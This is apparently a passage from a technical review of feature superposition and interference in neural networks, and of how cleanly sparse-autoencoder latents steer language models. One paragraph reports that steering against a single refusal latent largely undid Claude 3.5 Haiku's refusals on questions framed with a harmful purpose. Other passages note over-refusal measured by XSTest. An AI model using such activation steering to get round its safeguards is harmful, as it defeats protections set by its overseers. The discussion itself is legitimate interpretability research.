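With one unrelated feature, the threshold removes the interference, so the overlap is *benign*. With two unrelated features, the interference is *harmful* because it causes a false positive. When a text mentions both Christmas and December, the interference is *constructive* because it raises a true signal that the readout would otherwise miss. The overlap and the threshold are the same in every row.

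The last row shows the risk of relying on related features. The readout adds up the evidence regardless of its source, so enough talk of winter produces the same result as a mention of Christmas. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, these overlaps help only when texts like the one in the fourth row are more common than texts like the one in the fifth.

### How often features occur together

Overlap cannot affect a readout unless the other feature is active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turn this into a measurement for pairs of latents in a sparse autoencoder. Their *effective interference* is

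I_ij = (u_i·u_j) × π_ij × M_ij

Here u_i·u_j is the overlap between the two latents' directions, π_ij is the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and M_ij is the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose every active latent has the value 1. A pair with an overlap of 0.5 that is active together on one input in 100,000 has an effective interference of 0.000005. A pair with an overlap of 0.05 that is active together on one input in 100 has an effective interference of 0.0005, a hundred times as much.

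Overlap and effective interference can move in opposite directions, so tracking overlap alone can be misleading. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the total squared overlap between latents rose, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. Their analysis suggests this happens because, in the simplest design, where each latent reads and writes along the same direction, training pushes two latents towards a right angle only on inputs where both are active.

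Costa and Tolooshams call a pair's contribution to the squared length of the reconstruction constructive if it is positive and destructive if it is negative, but they warn that the sign does not show whether the contribution is beneficial. In SAEs that read and write along different directions, the magnitudes of the positive and negative contributions added up to roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the squared length. The contributions partly cancelled, so the net contribution was only about 15 to 25 per cent. These figures describe latents, so they depend on the SAE as well as on the network.

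How often two features occur together also determines whether a network should store them in opposite directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) compares the gain from adding a feature opposite an existing one with the harm from interference. For features that equal 1 when active and are each active with probability p, the gain is p(1 − p), the variance that the network would otherwise lose. The harm is 2q, where q is the chance that both features are active and cancel out. At p = 0.05, the arrangement helps if q is below about 0.024, which means that the second feature accompanies the first less than 47.5 per cent of the time. Independent features easily meet this condition, since the second accompanies the first only 5 per cent of the time, but related features such as "December" and "Christmas" might not.

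### Three directions at 120 degrees

In an example from Shi and colleagues, the same arrangement of feature directions works perfectly for some inputs and not at all for others. Three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so every pair has an overlap of −1/2. The network reads each feature along its own direction and applies a ReLU.

| Active features, each with value 1 | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
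|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readouts are exactly right, however large its value. When two are active, each halves the other's readout. A more elaborate decoder designed for features that are always 0 or 1 could correct this, because no other combination of such features produces the same activations. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The error grows if the three features become stronger.

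If the features are independent and each is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are rarely active together, and the expected squared error is about 0.004. A network that stored two of the features perfectly and output the mean of the third would have an error of 0.0475, about twelve times as much. If the three features only occurred together and with equal strength, the layer would carry no information about them.

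### Sign and threshold

The triangle works when only one feature is active because its overlaps are negative, so the ReLU removes the interference. Positive interference can make an absent feature look present. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind because a larger positive inner product makes these spurious activations more likely.

That classification suits toy networks with unrelated features, but the sign has the opposite effect when the feature is present. Negative interference then weakens its signal, as when two features of the triangle are active, and positive interference strengthens it. Negative overlap therefore suits features that rarely occur together, while positive overlap may suit features that usually do.

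A higher threshold can remove false positives, but only by missing more weak signals. In the Christmas example, raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 would remove both false positives, whose readouts are 0.6. It would also miss the text with a readout of 0.5, which mentions Christmas weakly alongside December. The best threshold depends on how often each kind of text occurs, so a network trained on one mixture of texts may have the wrong threshold for another.

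### Interference that carries information

Most toy networks have independent features, so they cannot show whether related features make interference useful. Prieto and colleagues used real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed prepositions and other very common words, then kept the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which of these words appeared. Such a list is called a *bag of words* because it ignores word order.

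The researchers trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million lists of words. Each word is a feature, so the researchers knew the true features without having to invent the correlations between them.

Their argument for constructive interference is easiest to follow without the ReLU. Measure each feature relative to its average, which the offset b can supply. The columns of W need not have length one, so the network rebuilds feature i as

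f̂_i = ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. Now suppose that the data are *low-rank*, meaning that the feature values vary along only m directions or fewer, although there are d features. For example, if two words always appear together, their values vary along one direction instead of two. The best linear network uses its m dimensions for the directions in which the data vary most, so in this case it loses nothing and f̂_i equals f_i on every input. Rearranging the formula gives

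Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i

The interference is now proportional to the feature's own value and has the same sign. The signal and the interference add up to exactly that value.

If two words always appear together, the network can store both in one dimension with w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2. Half of each word's value then comes from its own signal and half from the other word's interference. This example is slightly artificial, because we could call the pair one feature.

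The triangle is a better example if its features are "rock", "paper" and "scissors", with exactly one active in each round. Each feature has an average of 1/3, so when a player chooses rock, the values minus their averages are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. We can shorten the three vectors so that each has a squared length of 2/3 and each pair has an inner product of −1/3. The signal for rock is then 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Paper and scissors each add interference of (−1/3) × (−1/3) = 1/9, which brings the total to 2/3, the correct value, without a ReLU. The interference helps because the absence of paper and scissors is evidence for rock, and the overlap adds that evidence to the readout.

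Real text is only approximately low-rank. Some of its variation lies outside the m directions, so the interference contains errors as well as useful evidence. A ReLU and a negative offset can remove some of these errors, so a network can use constructive interference while filtering out some of the harmful interference.

Constructive interference also works with smaller weights. In a network that relies on filtering, each stored feature's vector must have a length of about one, so the squares of the weights add up to about d if the network stores all d features. In the low-rank solution, WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions, and the squares add up to m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. The average word's vector in the low-rank solution would have a squared length of 0.1, and if the data were low-rank, interference would supply 90 per cent of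 such a word's value. Weight decay, which many training methods use, therefore favours the low-rank solution.

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, where neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. From six dimensions upwards, it stored them in opposite pairs instead, and with 12 dimensions it made them all perpendicular. The change at six makes sense because six dimensions are just enough for 12 features in opposite pairs. The data stayed the same, so correlation alone does not determine which kind of overlap a network learns.

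### Clusters and a circle of months

In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text, words with related meanings had similar directions. When the networks had 200 dimensions, a two-dimensional map of the directions showed separate clusters for verbs, names, sports and other categories. Within the science cluster, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller groups. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about smaller weights.

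The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs with February and December more often than with August in the articles, and the same circle appears in the word counts before any network has trained on them. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though no two of these directions were perpendicular. The directions for words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they usually occur with.

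To see whether interference helped, the researchers compared how well the network rebuilt a word in real texts with how well it rebuilt the word alone. "Beatles" had an R² above 0.5 on new texts, but close to zero when it was the only active word. The network had not given it enough space to be recovered alone, and relied on other words, such as the band members' surnames. Interference improved the readout in 81 per cent of the texts that contained "Beatles" and 81 per cent of those that contained "Christmas", which had a readout of 0.2 on its own instead of the correct value of 1. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that often appears near "barometric", interference helped in every text.

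This is direct evidence that overlap can improve a readout in a network that has already learned to rely on related words. A wider network with perpendicular directions would recover "Beatles" without their help, so constructive interference makes good use of limited space but doesn't make limited space preferable.

Linear decoding also worked for fairly few words. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder to reach that level. Some of those words may still have benefited from related words, since a network can combine constructive interference with filtering. But most of the words the network could recover required the ReLU, because correlations alone were not enough.

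Words that the network barely represented, with an R² below 0.3, also clustered with words of related meaning. Several chemistry words in a text make others more likely, so the network can predict that more are present without identifying which ones. Clear clusters of feature directions are therefore weak evidence that a network represents each feature accurately.

All of these networks were trained to reproduce the words in their input, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token. The researchers also found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far. Correlations could plausibly explain the same shapes in large language models, but these experiments do not rule out other explanations.

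### Twelve features or one?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe these circles differently. They treat "day of the week" as a single two-dimensional feature, with Monday and Tuesday as two of its values. On this description, the similarity between the Monday and Tuesday directions means that two values of one feature are close together, not that two features interfere.

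Deciding when several dimensions form one feature requires a rule, since otherwise any group of features would count as one. Under one such rule, a feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, because a point's position along one axis limits where it can be along the other, and no axis has most of the points near zero.

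To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and scored each group on how hard it was to split. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They could not interpret many of the other high-scoring groups, so it is unclear how common such features are.

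They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers moved its activations to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of each activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the starting day that the model needs for this task.

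Prieto and colleagues explain how co-occurring words can produce a circle, and Engels and colleagues show that a model can calculate with one. These findings are compatible, since a circle could arise from correlations and later become useful for arithmetic. GPT-2 is consistent with this, because it has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 arithmetic questions about days. It probably did not learn the circle for this kind of arithmetic, although it may use it for something else.

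Some circles and maps arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the network arranged them as a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not trained on with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent, but it fell to 22 per cent when they removed those directions.

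They call coordinates *value-coding* features, because the network represents a quantity, and contrast them with *presence-coding* features, which record whether something such as a word is present. The distinction affects how we count overlap. The map has many overlapping directions if each city is a feature, but may have none if the features are the two coordinates. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the geometry matches what occurs together in the data, as it does for the months but not for the cities.

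Researchers also disagree about whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, with similar shifts for the other days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines another explanation for points that seem to lie between days: the preceding text shifts the representation without moving it round the circle. To tell the two apart, the paper uses 32,799 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, replacing that word with each of the seven days in turn. A shift that is the same for all seven days cannot be movement round the circle. However, it also can't explain the early and late result, because it would push every day in the same direction rather than towards its own neighbour.

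### Incidental and structural interference

Before Prieto and colleagues' experiments, Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* used the weekday circle to argue that superposition is an incomplete theory. If directions overlapped only because there is too little room, any set of nearly perpendicular directions would work, and a list of a layer's features and when each is active would describe the layer completely. The post argues that such a list would omit the order of the days, which the network needs. It also points to the rich patterns in maps of SAE latents, and to feature splitting, which gives related latents similar directions.

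The post discusses whether a list of the correlations between features would fill the gap. The experiments on Wikipedia text suggest that it would for the months, whose order follows from how often they occur together. It would not for the map of cities, which had no correlations to list. The post gives substantial weight to a new theory that would replace superposition, but so far the evidence on clusters and months seems easier to fit into an extended theory of superposition, in which correlations influence where the directions go.

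Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, name the two reasons for overlap. *Incidental interference* occurs when a network puts unrelated features in the same dimensions to save space. Their example is "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", since few texts discuss both. *Structural interference* occurs when the overlap reflects a relationship between the features, as with the days of the week. An interpretability method should try to undo incidental interference, but it would lose information if it undid structural interference.

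Ivanov and colleagues' main example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. A method that returns five separate directions does not show which of them belong together. To recover the groups, they add up the matrices w_i w_iᵀ for all the features, which gives the *frame operator* F = WWᵀ. In this example, F stretches every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector along the line by 2. Features that F stretches by different amounts are perpendicular and cannot interfere, so F separates the two groups, whatever order the features are listed in.

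This method narrows down which features can interfere, but it can miss boundaries between groups. Two unrelated triangles in perpendicular planes would both have a stretch of 3/2, so the stretch alone would not separate them. The geometry also does not show whether the interference is structural. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks formed triangles from independent features purely to save space, and those triangles have the same shape as the one for rock, paper and scissors.

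Training the same network several times helps to tell the two kinds of overlap apart. Overlaps determined by a relationship in the data should be similar across runs, whereas incidental ones should vary. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test of this with groups of ten toy networks, correlating the overlaps between features in one network with those between the same features in another, for each pair of networks. With 30 features in 10 dimensions, the average correlation was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when a global pattern of correlations linked them. The interference weights in Olah and colleagues' toy networks also differed between training runs, which fits the uncorrelated case.

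Structural interference can help or harm, depending on the input. The words "incidental" and "structural" describe why two directions overlap, while "harmful", "benign" and "constructive" describe how the overlap affects a readout on particular inputs. An incidental overlap between marine biology and algebra is benign until a text discusses both. The structural overlap between December and Christmas helps in most texts about Christmas, but can cause a false positive for Christmas in a report on December weather. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) makes the stronger claim that non-perpendicular directions encode how features combine to produce new meanings, but tests it on only one model, which has 3 billion parameters.

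### When the usual correlations fail

Constructive interference depends on the correlations in the training data, and a network has no mechanism for detecting whether they hold for a new input. Prieto and colleagues note that interference will match the signal less closely when a text's correlations differ from those in training. For their "Christmas" feature, for example, a negative offset keeps the network from detecting Christmas in every text about winter, but it also makes the readout too low when Christmas appears in an unusual context.

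Overlap can make a feature harder to detect when the features that usually accompany it are absent. For example, an article about employment law might mention Christmas without any of the usual words around it. A network with a perpendicular Christmas direction would detect Christmas equally well in any context, but would need more room to store it. Overlap can also cause a network to detect a feature that is absent, when an input contains several related features that normally accompany it. Unusual inputs can also bring unrelated features together, so that overlaps that were harmless throughout training become harmful. These combinations could arise by accident, an attacker could choose them, or steering could produce them inside the network.

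An average over ordinary text can hide all of these failures, because the inputs that cause them are rare. Testing for them requires separate measurements on different groups of inputs:

| Case | Expected effect | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features that rarely occur together | Benign overlap, because interference is rare and a threshold can remove much of it | Effective interference close to zero, even if the overlap is large |
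| Unrelated features that often occur together | Harmful interference, with false positives if the overlap is positive and weakened signals if it is negative | Readout error on inputs with both features, compared with inputs that have only one |
| Related features in their usual context | Constructive interference, which strengthens weak but true signals | Readout error for a feature in context and alone, plus the rate of false positives when the context occurs without the feature |
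| An unusual input | Missed features when the usual context is absent, and false positives when unrelated features combine or the context occurs alone | Readout error on inputs that break the training correlations, compared with ordinary inputs |

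## Whether monosemantic directions steer more cleanly

*Steering* a network means changing its behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, or by fixing a latent at a chosen value. A direction can have one meaning and still overlap with many others, so steering along it may change more than the one property that people who favour monosemantic features expect it to change. Overlaps that are harmless on ordinary text may matter during steering, which often pushes a feature to several times its normal value.

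### How a push spreads

To steer with feature i at strength α, we add αw_i to the activations. The readout of another feature j becomes

w_j·(h + αw_i) = w_j·h + α(w_i·w_j)

Steering with one feature shifts another feature's readout by the steering strength times the overlap between their directions. In the earlier Christmas example, the interference from one unrelated feature was 0.3, just below the threshold of 0.35. Steering with that feature at a strength of 10 would raise the Christmas readout by 3, and the network would detect Christmas in every text. Fixing a latent at the value α works the same way, except that the strength is α minus the latent's current value.

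Small overlaps can matter too if there are enough of them. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so a push of 10 shifts a typical readout by about 0.2. Some overlaps are larger, and the number of readouts that pass a threshold rises steeply as the push gets stronger. Suppose the layer has 16,384 random feature directions, all inactive, and every readout has a threshold of 0.35. A push of 5 along one direction wrongly turns on about 6 other features, a push of 10 turns on about 760, and a push of 20 turns on about 3,300.

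The latent directions of sparse autoencoders overlap more than random directions would. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured overlaps for 100 latents in an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The average overlap between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's was 0.39, compared with about 0.08 expected for 16,384 random directions. In a wider SAE with 65,536 latents, the average was 0.55. A push of 10 along one latent's direction would therefore shift its nearest neighbour's readout by about 4 in the smaller SAE and 5.5 in the wider one. Some of this overlap may come from feature absorption in the SAE rather than from the network.

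Overlap between feature directions does not always cause a side effect, because the network may read feature j along a direction other than w_j. If that direction is perpendicular to w_i, a push along w_i does not change the readout. The sensitivity of later parts of the network to the push is a better guide than overlap. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) approximates the change in a later latent as α(g_j·w_i), where g_j is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises that latent the most. This approximation holds only for small pushes.

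We can also choose the push to avoid a particular side effect. If w_i and w_j overlap by 0.3, a push along w_i − 0.3w_j leaves the readout along w_j unchanged and has 91 per cent of the effect on feature i that a push along w_i would have. The same method can protect several features, but each added feature may weaken the effect on feature i further. It cannot protect all the other features in a crowded layer, because their directions usually span the whole space, so no direction is perpendicular to them all.

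Steering with a monosemantic direction removes only some side effects. Suppose the cat and car features are perpendicular and someone steers with a direction halfway between them. A push of 10 raises both by about 7. Steering with the cat direction instead leaves the car feature unchanged, but it still affects any feature that overlaps with the cat direction.

### Three causes of side effects

Steering has an *off-target effect* when it changes behaviour it was meant to leave alone. Overlap between directions is one possible cause, and a real correlation between concepts is another. A model steered towards Christmas may start to mention snow because it has learned that the two go together, and it might do this even if the directions for Christmas and snow were perpendicular. Prompting the model to write about Christmas would probably have the same effect, so comparing steering with prompting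 could help identify this cause.

A large steering vector can also push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. Training doesn't determine how those layers respond to an activation several times longer than usual, so the output may break down whichever direction we choose. Steering with a random vector of the same length would be a useful control, since it tests for damage that has little to do with the chosen feature.

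These causes need different remedies. Perpendicular directions would remove the side effects due to overlap but leave the others. A weaker push would reduce all three, but also the intended effect. If two concepts are related in the world, separating them may not be desirable. Many steering experiments measure only the intended effect and general output quality, which is not enough to tell the causes apart.

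### SAE latents against other methods

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of making a language model include a chosen concept in its answers. It uses two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. A language model gives every answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

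Shi and colleagues report these average scores:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.894 |
| Rank-one finetuning | Trains an adjustment along a single direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | Steers with the latent whose label matches the concept | 0.165 |

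The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, for an answer that gets 1 on all three measures. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one answer in six scored above 0 on all three. Difference in means did a little better than SAE latents, winning 58.7 per cent of the comparisons on individual concepts, with ties counted as half a win.

The competing methods had advantages over the SAEs that explain the result. Difference in means and finetuning learn from examples of the requested concept, and *AxBench* includes templates for prompting a language model to write them. SAEs learn their latents without information about which concepts will be requested. Prompting benefits from developers training these models to follow instructions. The result still matters to someone who wants to control a model, because they care mainly about which method works.

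Poor labels are part of the explanation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the benchmark's automatic labels with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They scored each latent in Gemma 2 9B on how well its activity predicted which posts had each tag. They discarded latents that barely changed the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. With a separate steering strength for each latent, these came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method, but still did worse than prompting.

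This shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for every concept a user might request. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents and kept the concepts that fitted them best, whereas AxBench starts with a list of concepts. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from tuning the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used the same strength for every latent, while Shi and colleagues say that the strength was chosen separately for each concept and method.

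Choosing a latent by its description alone is unreliable. Shi and colleagues describe a test from a May 2026 update on circuits research, in which a language model had to pick which of three to five similar latents would steer a prompt in a given way. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each latent. Adding information about each latent's effects on the output and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355.

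Steering a single well-chosen latent can have a large effect. In a November 2025 update that Shi and colleagues also describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding a harmful purpose to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48.1 per cent, and steering against a single refusal latent raised it to 93 per cent. The update did not report a broad test of what else the steering changed.

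None of these results directly tests whether monosemantic directions steer cleanly. The AxBench score falls if steering makes an answer incoherent or stops it from following the instruction, but it doesn't measure whether an answer steered toward baseball also becomes more cheerful or less accurate. Stronger steering made models worse at following instructions at every layer and with every method, so this problem is not specific to SAE latents or to any one way of finding a direction.

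Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, provide better evidence on side effects. They chose latents whose activity correlated with correct answers, set each one's strength to its average value when the model answered correctly, and steered with one latent in each layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent, close to the 55.8 per cent reached by finetuning. But of the answers that changed, 21 per cent went from right to wrong with steering, compared with 41 per cent with finetuning.

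The difference is larger than it appears from these percentages. If every changed answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, steering changed about 6 per cent of all answers and finetuning about 20 per cent. Steering would then have made about 1 per cent of all answers go from right to wrong, and finetuning about 8 per cent, for nearly the same overall gain.

Cho and colleagues also compared the latents with a difference-in-means vector, which is a closer test of monosemantic directions. The model was about equally accurate on MMLU with either. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the latents left the score almost unchanged at 87 per cent, while the difference vector lowered it from 86 to 73 per cent. This fits the idea that a difference vector includes unwanted features, but the vector's XSTest score had a standard deviation of 17.5 points between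 runs. The latents also lowered average accuracy on a test of mathematical reasoning from 54 to 40 per cent, with even larger variation between runs.

### Crowded latents can be easier to steer

Khan and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours needed less strength to steer a model than latents with few, the opposite of what we would expect if overlap spoiled steering. They chose latents that were more active on unsafe prompts than on ordinary text and that affected the model's output. They then steered with each latent on 100 prompts, at strengths from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the share of refusals by 10 percentage points.

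A latent's crowding is its average overlap with its 50 nearest neighbours. In the wider SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between crowding and the steering strength required was ρ = −0.435 for the 89 latents that reached the target, so more crowded latents tended to need weaker steering. The correlation was strongest in Gemma 2 9B (−0.546, for 73 latents) and was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. It disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B and among the latents in Qwen3 8B that reached the target.

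Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along a crowded latent also activates its neighbours, which often promote refusal too. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents had an average overlap of 0.129 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents. Their explanation is plausible, but they defined the refusal direction as the average of the latents they studied, so a latent near the centre of that group would tend to have neighbours that point that way anyway.

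If the explanation is right, structural overlap helps steering in this case because the neighbours contribute to the same behaviour. This may be useful for increasing refusals in general, but a model meant to refuse only requests about weapons may start refusing medical questions as well.

Steering with a smaller push could also reduce side effects on distant features. Suppose a crowded latent requires a push of 3 and overlaps with its neighbours by 0.3, while an isolated latent requires a push of 9 and overlaps with its neighbours by 0.1. Steering either one shifts its neighbours' readouts by 0.9. If both overlap with a typical unrelated feature by 0.02, steering the isolated latent shifts that feature's readout by 0.18, and steering the crowded one shifts it by only 0.06. Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects, so we don't know whether crowded latents steer more cleanly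 overall.

Their measure also has limited practical use so far. It ranks latents moderately well but explains almost none of the variation in the steering strength they need, perhaps because Khan and colleagues tested only a few strengths. Their automatic test for refusals, which looked for phrases such as "I cannot", missed about 43 per cent of the refusals that a second judge found, and they think this weakened the correlations.

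### Predicting side effects from geometry

Duan provides the clearest evidence here that overlap and side effects go together. For 300 latents in each of four language models, he added the latent's direction to the activations at a strength of 1 and counted how many of a fixed set of latents in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor of this count was crowding, or how much a latent's direction overlapped with its nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.466.

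In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of this count was a latent's direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens, rather than crowding, with correlations of 0.391 and 0.464. A predictive model that used only geometric measures predicted the count well in GPT-2 small and Llama (0.51 and 0.54), moderately in Gemma 2 2B (0.33) and hardly at all in Pythia (0.09). In Llama, some of these measures may reflect steering strength rather than overlap, because the latents' directions had different lengths and longer directions steer more strongly.

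Duan then used his measures to choose two groups of untested latents with similar expected effects on the output, one he predicted would be clean and one he predicted would be messy. Relative to the size of their effect, the clean group changed 13 per cent fewer later latents than the messy group in GPT-2 small and 26 per cent fewer in Llama. The difference was very small in Gemma and not statistically significant in Pythia. The GPT-2 predictions used only geometry, but the result did not pass the strictest correction for multiple tests.

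This count includes changes that a user might want. If steering towards Christmas turns on a later latent for December, the count rises whether the cause is overlap or a real correlation between the two concepts. Duan's results show that we can partly predict how widely steering effects will spread, but they don't separate these two causes. They make excessive steering strength a less likely explanation in GPT-2 small and Llama, where the clean and messy groups had effects of similar size.

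### Finding the right direction

Overlap might also make it harder to find the right direction. Many researchers steer with the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and activations for answers that don't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, tested such vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

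The thesis attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that no single direction represents well. It also reports that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, yet the vectors worked about equally well, which is harder to explain if each behaviour has one correct direction. The vectors presumably shared a useful part and differed elsewhere. These differences would barely affect the results of a test of the intended behaviour, but they could cause different side effects.

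Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, examined the role of overlap more directly. Across 38 datasets and six models, the best predictor of successful steering was a signal-to-noise ratio, which had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The ratio is the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two groups of answers. To find out what it measures, they made artificial activations with one target feature and many noise features, and varied the number of active noise features and the largest overlap between any two features.

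In the artificial data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the average difference matched the true target direction. It correlated more weakly with the number of active noise features (−0.33) and hardly at all with the largest overlap (−0.01). This suggests that steering depends much more on finding the right direction than on whether features overlap.

However, the artificial data made overlap easy to deal with. The noise features were active at random, regardless of an example's group, so they would mostly cancel out when averaged. In real text, features that often accompany the target would not cancel. If most examples of honest answers are also polite, the average difference will include politeness, whether or not the two directions overlap. The largest overlap between any two features may also involve neither the target nor anything that matters for steering. Bhattarai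 and Alhanai measured only the target behaviour, so their result provides little evidence about side effects.

### Side effects in radiology reports

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, steered MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A side effect of steering such a model can be a false finding in a patient's record. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents and found that only 288 had descriptions that predicted their activity well. They steered with latents from this more interpretable group on 7,906 cases and used a language model to score the intended and unintended changes in each report.

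Steering produced more unintended changes than intended ones. The best latent gave a purely intended change in only 11.3 per cent of cases. Averaged over all the latents, about 35 per cent of cases showed no change. Three latents changed something unrelated in more than half the cases while having almost no intended effect. One of these supposedly represented doctors reporting a finding by telephone. In one example, it made the model add a collapsed lung and fluid around the left lung.

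Some side effects reflected real medical correlations. When Bouzid and colleagues steered towards fluid around the lungs, the model's report also included partial lung collapse, which often accompanies it. But they judged that most of the unintended changes did not have such a cause. They suggest poorly separated latents, nonlinear representations, the steering method and the scoring as other possible causes, but consider these explanations speculative. Some changes counted as unintended only because the original report was vague and the new one was more specific.

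The steering strength may also have been a problem. Bouzid and colleagues chose a strength of 10 because it made visible changes while, in their view, keeping activations within the normal range. But the activations had an average length of about 22, so if a latent's direction has length one, the vector they added at every token was nearly half as long as the average activation. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how many of the false findings come from the vector's size. The study is good evidence that a clear label does not guarantee clean steering, but we can't tell from it whether overlap or excessive strength caused the false findings.

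### Studies that separate the causes

A study of image generators by Cassano and colleagues (2026), described by Shi and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that large pushes cause damage. Existing methods remove a concept from an image by setting the concept's SAE latents to strongly negative values. At the median strength, 45 to 100 per cent of edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. Visible flaws appeared in 43 to 61 per cent of images, compared with 1 or 2 per cent without editing. Weaker edits left some of the concept in place.

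The researchers then used the latents only to find where the concept appeared in the image, and replaced the activations there. For one method, this reduced the share of flawed images from 57 to 16.3 per cent. The locations were therefore right, and most of the damage came from how the method changed the activations. Together with the abnormal lengths, this points to excessive strength as the main cause. But replacing the activations avoids pushing along any direction, so overlap could have caused some of the original damage.

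Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) tested steering in a model of clinical recordings. They fixed a growing number of selected latents at the average values of a target group, such as healthy patients, and measured how far this changed the target concept and other concepts. To control for general damage, they subtracted the change expected from fixing random latents. They could steer some concepts selectively, but could not suppress age and disease independently of each other.

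The random comparison makes general damage an unlikely explanation for this link between age and disease. The directions may overlap, or the latents may reflect a real association, since many diseases are more common in older people. Training the model on data in which age and disease are unrelated, then checking whether the link remains, could separate these possibilities.

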